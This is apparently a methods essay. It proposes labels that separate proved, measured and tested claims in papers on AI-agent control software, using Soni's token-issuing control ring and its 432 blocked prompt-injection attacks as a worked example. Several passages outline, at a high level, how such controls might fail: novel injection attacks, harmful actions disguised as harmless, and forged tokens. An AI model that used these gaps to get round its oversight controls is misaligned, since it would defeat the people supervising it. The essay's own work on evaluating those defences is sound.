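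A label for a proved result can also be wrongly applied to a measured one. Soni found that two parts of the control software, which combine safety warnings and choose a model, added 0.021 milliseconds to requests that took about 270 milliseconds. Soni concludes from this that "provable governance is effectively free". But Soni measured the delay in one run on particular hardware, and the proofs provide no evidence about it.

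### Perfect scores and missing sample sizes

Soni also tested Antahkarana against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. Antahkarana blocked all 432 attacks. If these were an independent random sample of the attacks it will face, the 95% upper limit on the share that succeed would be 0.69%. But if the 432 were variations on 20 basic attacks, the evidence might be closer to 20 independent tests, which would put the limit at about 14%. Neither limit applies to an attacker who studies the software and designs a new attack.

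Soni concludes that the language model "cannot be made to do anything", because only the control ring, the component that issues tokens, can authorise an action. INV-1 supports part of this by ruling out any action without a token. But the ring could still issue a token for a harmful action that looks harmless. The evidence for how well the ring decides when to issue tokens comes from the 432 tests, so the claim that attacks never succeed is partly proved and partly tested.

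Other perfect scores lack a sample size. The software's original risk detector missed 50%, 58% and 67% of the cases it should have caught on three test sets, and a tuned version missed none. The original's rates match 6, 7 and 8 misses out of 12 such cases, but many larger sets could give the same rounded figures. Zero misses would put the upper limit on the tuned version's miss rate at 22% if a set had 12 such cases and at 0.3% if it had 1,000.

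The same problem affects imperfect results. In a test of self-improvement, a small model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70%. A 95% interval for the 70% figure would run from about 35% to 93% if there were 10 questions, and from about 60% to 79% if there were 100.

Soni correctly labels the fall in ECE under the abstention rules, from 0.42 to 0.29, as "measured, not proved". But the text gives no sample size, binning method or interval, so a reader can't tell how much of either figure is noise. It also doesn't report how often the software abstained. If the second figure leaves out those cases, the two ECEs were computed on different sets of answers. The text also gives no target for ECE, although the release-gate method depends on setting targets in advance.

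Even a correct label therefore has to come with the details a reader needs to weigh that kind of result.

### Six labels

The scheme below is a proposal, not an established standard. Most of the details it requires are ones that a careful reader of Soni's paper would have to ask about.

| Label | What supports the claim | What the paper must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for a model | A search of every reachable state, or a proof by induction | The exact condition; size limits and state count; whether the search finished; what the model leaves out; how anyone compared it with the code |
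| Proved under a stated distribution | An exact calculation from given probabilities | The distribution, and where each number in it came from |
| Guaranteed with stated confidence | A theorem applied to a sample | The theorem and its assumptions; the sample size and confidence level; which choices came before the data |
| Measured | A statistic computed from observed cases | The number and source of the cases; who marked them; exclusions and abstentions; the formula, including any bins; an interval and what it covers |
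| Tested without failure | A series of tests that all passed | The number of tests and how they were chosen; the upper limit on the failure rate, if the tests are a random sample; any earlier runs that failed |
| Assumed | No direct evidence in the paper | The assumption, and which claims depend on it |

Papers should label each claim as proved or measured, rather than apply one label to the whole paper. The label should appear wherever the claim does, including in the abstract and the results table.

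Some labels are easy to confuse. The earlier calculation for a fixed mix of tax and office questions is "proved under a stated distribution", but a claim about the real assistant based on marked answers is "measured". An ordinary bootstrap interval is also "measured", because its confidence level is only approximate. "Guaranteed with stated confidence" requires a theorem that holds for the actual sample size.

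"Tested without failure" is technically a kind of measurement, but it has its own label because a score of 100% looks like a proof and because the usual confidence interval formulas don't work at 100%. For example, resampling 40 passes always gives 40 passes, so a bootstrap interval has zero width.

When a conclusion depends on several claims, the paper should label each claim and give the conclusion the same label as the weakest one. For example, if a proof relies on a measured number, its conclusion should be labeled "measured."

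### Four sentences rewritten

The company might write that "the permission rule is formally verified". With a label and the required details, this becomes:

> Proved for a model: in a model of one payment request, which has five reachable states, the assistant never acts unless the approving program has allowed the request. The search covered every reachable state and caught both faulty models we tried. One engineer compared the model with the code by reading both. The model leaves out network failures.

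An editor would probably cut the last two sentences first, but a reader can use them to work out where to look for a fault that the proof missed.

"The software blocks all prompt injection attacks" is a fair summary of how many people would remember Soni's result. A more accurate version is:

> Tested without failure: In tests with one 7-billion-parameter model, the software blocked all 432 attacks in our test set. If these were an independent random sample of future attacks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share that succeed would be 0.69%. Attackers can choose attacks unlike those in our set, so this limit may not hold for future attacks.

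The company's claim that "the assistant is well calibrated" needs a number and something to compare it with. Using the sample of 200 answers from earlier, it could write:

> Measured: the binned ECE, with three equal-width bins, was 0.059 on 200 answers that we drew at random from those staff received in March. A perfectly calibrated assistant with the same scores would average about 0.038 and would exceed 0.059 roughly one time in ten. One accountant marked the answers, and we excluded none.

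The result no longer seems like much evidence either way. "Well calibrated" was the wrong description, and reporting only "ECE = 0.059" would have hidden how weak the evidence is.

The fourth sentence combines a proof with a measurement. Suppose the approving program issues a token automatically when the assistant gives at least 0.9 confidence that an invoice is genuine, and sends all other invoices to a person. The company writes that "a verified confidence gate ensures that automatic payments are safe". A better version separates the two parts:

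> We proved for a model that every automatic payment is for an invoice with a confidence of at least 0.9. We measured how often invoices with that confidence are genuine by drawing 400 at random, of which 372 were genuine (93%, with a 95% interval of 90% to 95%).

Together, these results suggest that about 7% of automatic payments would go to invoices that aren't genuine. That figure is a measured result, because the proof covers only which invoices are paid automatically.

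The company could also use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a lower limit of about 87% on the share that are genuine. It could label this "guaranteed with 95% confidence" if it fixed the sample size in advance and future invoices come from the same distribution. The second condition may fail once the gate is in use, because fraudsters will have a reason to write invoices that score above 0.9.

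### Existing labels for claims by AI agents

Several recent proposals label claims, mostly the individual statements that agents make. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, sorts these statements into four types, based on a classical Indian theory of knowledge. A measurement claim reports a recorded value, an inference claim applies a rule to premises, an analogy claim compares one case with another, and a citation claim refers to a source. Each type has an operation that returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". Kadaboina designed the system for fields such as lending and insurance, where an auditor may need to recheck a decision.

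In one example, an agent decides that an insurance applicant qualifies for a particular price. The measurement claim passes if the applicant's debts, credit score and claims history match the records. The inference claim passes if the pricing rule gives the stated result for those values, and the citation claim passes if the company's policy contains the rule. All three can pass even if the rule is unfair or predicts nothing. Kadaboina states that the system verifies only the record of a decision, and that the regulator still has to judge the decision itself.

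A calibration figure would fit well into a measurement claim, which has fields for the method and the uncertainty. If the agent stated that its ECE is 0.05, the claim would pass as long as the evaluation log contained 0.05, even if the log came from only ten answers. The claim's type shows where the number came from, but a reader still needs the other fields to judge it.

Analogy claims, one of the four types, have the same fault that the labels are meant to prevent. If an analogy claim includes a similarity score, "verified" means that recalculating the score gives the same value, within a tolerance. If it has no score, "verified" means only that the calculation ran. Kadaboina points this out and suggests a separate status for claims without a score in a later version.

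The evidence for the system is also mixed. The three small searches covered 38,563 distinct states in total, with the audit log limited to six entries, and found no violations. The Python program passed 84 tests, five of them property-based. Kadaboina writes that the searches and tests together provide "end-to-end correctness coverage", but neither shows that the program always follows the models.

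Kadaboina is more careful with a small study of language models that review code, reporting intervals and warning that the problems used to choose the prompts overlapped with the test problems, which could make the results look too good. One bootstrap interval is still misleading. It runs from 100% to 100% because a group of three models caught all 40 faulty programs from one collection. If those programs were a random sample, the zero-failure formula would put a 95% upper limit of about 7% on the share of faults that the group misses.

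*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) uses the same Indian categories to separate what an agent observed from what it inferred. In its example, a medical agent reports a blood pressure of 120/80 and adds that this suggests a low risk of heart disease. A yes-or-no check would have to accept the second statement as fact or reject it as an invention. Labels let the user see both statements and give them different weight. The same reasoning supports using six labels for research results instead of a single column of ticks.

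Labels help only if readers know what they mean. *EIO-Agents* (2026) describes an agent evaluation scheme that marks each claim "PROVEN" or "UNPROVEN". A claim counts as proven if a fixed program or a person decided it, if it cites evidence that can show the behaviour in question, and if it either describes that behaviour exactly or has held up on repetition. This is a sensible way to decide which findings to trust, and it rightly excludes claims that only a language model has judged. But a person's decision that an answer was rude could also be marked "PROVEN", even though it is not a mathematical proof, so "confirmed" would be a safer word.

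He and Yu (2026), in *The Cognitive Continuity Test*, show how a paper can separate proved results from measured ones. Their program checks whether a change to an agent's stored memories, beliefs or permissions follows a policy. They prove that any change the program accepts follows the policy, but only under four assumptions, two of which include the correctness of the individual checks. They state that neither the theorem nor agreement with test cases proves that those assumptions hold for their own code.

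He and Yu's program gave the expected verdict on all 1,152 held-out test cases. They describe this as conformance to synthetic cases, and call a further set of passing tests "bounded regression evidence, not a proof of semantic soundness". They warn that a zero-width interval at 0% or 100% does not limit the error rate in a wider population. They did not run a planned comparison with another method, so the results table marks that row "Unavailable". The abstract includes several of these limits, which makes it rather dense but clearly distinguishes the tests from the theorem.

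### Conference checklists and evaluation guidance

Machine learning researchers already fill in a disclosure form. NeurIPS (2026), one of the field's main conferences, rejects any paper without its checklist of 16 questions. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" to each and add a short explanation. Four of the questions are especially relevant to proved and measured results:

- Do the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope?
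- Does the paper discuss its limitations?
- Does it give the full assumptions and a complete proof for each theoretical result?
- Does it report error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance?

The guidelines under these questions cover much of the proposed scheme. Authors should state which source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them, what they assumed, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. To encourage honest answers, the checklist states that "no" is generally not a reason for rejection and that reviewers are instructed not to penalise honesty about limitations.

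Answering the first question might have drawn attention to the word "recorded" in Soni's abstract, and answering the last would have shown that the ECE lacks an interval. But each question gets one answer for the whole paper, so for a paper with both proofs and measurements, the answers about proofs and error bars can be "yes" even if a sentence in the abstract is ambiguous. The checklist also doesn't specify whether an exhaustive search of a model counts as a theoretical result or an experiment. The search proves something, but a reader confirms it by running a program.

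In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) also asks authors to choose a contribution type, such as "general", "theory" or "negative results". Reviewers judge a theory paper mainly on whether its claims are correct, and may not mark it down for lacking experiments. These types help assign standards to whole papers, but a paper such as Soni's needs a different standard for almost every row of its results table.

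*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of measured result that are both called "accuracy". As the trade publication ExecutiveGov summarises it, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions.

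The ECE on a benchmark differs in the same way from the ECE on other questions. If a paper reports "80% accuracy" without specifying whether the figure describes only the benchmark or estimates accuracy on other questions, readers can't tell whether an interval is missing.

Keller and colleagues recommend choosing an explicit statistical model. One option, a generalized linear mixed model, can estimate both how difficult each question is and how well a language model performs, but it adds its own assumptions. Future Ethics, a research group that endorses the approach, concludes that evaluators should disclose these assumptions and sometimes report results from more than one statistical model.

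This guidance is still developing. Early in 2026, NIST requested comments on a draft guide to benchmark evaluations in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a broader framework for the testing, evaluation, verification and validation of many kinds of AI system. Because this framework covers all four activities, it is even more important to distinguish their results.

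Guidance on proofs is harder to find. OSSASAI's *Formal verification*, part of a set of security controls for AI agents, accepts formal methods as evidence for important invariants. It calls for the model files, logs of the verification runs, and the results with their bounds. These records would have included Soni's 291 states. It also lists two checks: the models must compile and verify, and no invariant may fail. A placeholder that always returns "true" would pass both, so the control would be stronger if it also called for a broken model that the checker must reject.

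### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and connects each one to evidence. Safety engineers use assurance cases for systems like railways and nuclear plants, where no single test or proof could support the main claim.

For the company, the main claim might be that the assistant may pay invoices of up to $500 without a person's approval. It could rest on four smaller claims:

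| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| No payment goes ahead without an allowed request | Proved for a model |
| The payment software doesn't send a payment twice after a timeout | Tested without failure, 2,000 simulated timeouts |
| Of invoices with at least 0.9 confidence, 93% are genuine | Measured, 400 invoices |
| Nobody outside the approving program can create a token | Assumed |

Setting out the argument this way makes its weak points easier to find. The company might decide that paying 7% of the money to the wrong people is unacceptable, and a better proof of the first claim would not fix that. Or it might decide that the fourth claim is too important to assume, and pay a security firm to try to forge a token.

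*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a similar structure for records of what agents and their supervisors do. Each evidence claim names an event, the property asserted about it, the mechanism that supports the property, the assumptions, a limitation and the threats it addresses. For example, a cryptographic digest (a short code computed from a record) can show that nobody has altered the record of a human approval since an outside service stored the code. The limitation would be that the digest can't show that the person read the request before approving it.

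The proposal requires a limitation for every claim, while the NeurIPS checklist requires limitations only for the paper as a whole. But the proposal doesn't yet have rules for combining claims or resolving conflicts between them, and the six labels largely lack such rules too. "Use the weakest label" is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't cover how the company should weigh a narrow proof against a broad measurement, and the four claims in the table don't together give a probability that a payment is safe.

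### The cost of labelling

Many researchers feel they already have too many forms to complete. Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, complains of "statistics creep" in the NeurIPS checklist. The question about error bars was a single sentence in 2023. In 2024 the conference added detailed instructions on sources of variation, methods and assumptions, and the 2026 version has nine guidelines under that question. Reviewers also have to read the answers. Wielinga, in a student project at Delft University of Technology, describes the checklists as a significant burden on reviewers and tests whether a language model could do part of the work. The model was good at sorting papers into empirical, theoretical and hybrid, but a hybrid paper needs a label for each claim.

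The objection is partly right, because a few of the disclosures take real work. Someone has to compare the model with the code, and an interval may require marking more answers. But the researchers already know most of the details, such as the number of states or bins. Labels can also reduce the work by showing which questions don't apply, since nobody has to report error bars for an exhaustive search or give a proof for a measured ECE.

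Nor do labels have to make a paper longer. The sentence on the permission rule in Soni's first abstract has 38 words. A labelled version could read:

> In a 291-state model that omits the learned scoring function, no action goes ahead without a token from the control ring (proved). The model also accepted one million synthetic legal traces (tested without failure).

This has 34 words, and it includes the number of states, the main omission and the correct description of the traces.

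Readers might still ignore the labels, or authors might apply them as carelessly as they now use "verified". Researchers could easily test whether readers ignore them. They could give one group an abstract with labels and another group the same abstract without them, then ask both groups what observation would show that each claim was false.

### Too much trust in "proved"

A more worrying objection is that "proved" is a strong word for a result about a small model. The manager who approves the assistant may read "proved for a model" as "proved" and conclude that the payments are safe. But the model has five states and no network, and it allows the approving program to accept a forged invoice. A measured error rate of 7% might make the manager more careful than a proof with no mention of errors.

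A paper that never used "proved" would hide a real difference in the evidence. Within the model, a proof also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, while the 432 blocked attacks don't show that other attacks would fail. The phrase "checked in every state of a model" is also accurate, and it is probably the better choice for a headline or a slide, where any qualification of "proved" would be lost.

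Reporting the number of states doesn't solve the problem, because people can misread that too. A search of five states is as complete as a search of 7.7 million if both end with an empty queue, though the larger one sounds more convincing. The larger number may only mean that the design is more complicated. The model's omissions matter more to the manager, so the sentence that contains "proved" should also name the most important one. For Soni's software this is the learned scoring function, and for the company's assistant it is whether the invoice is genuine.
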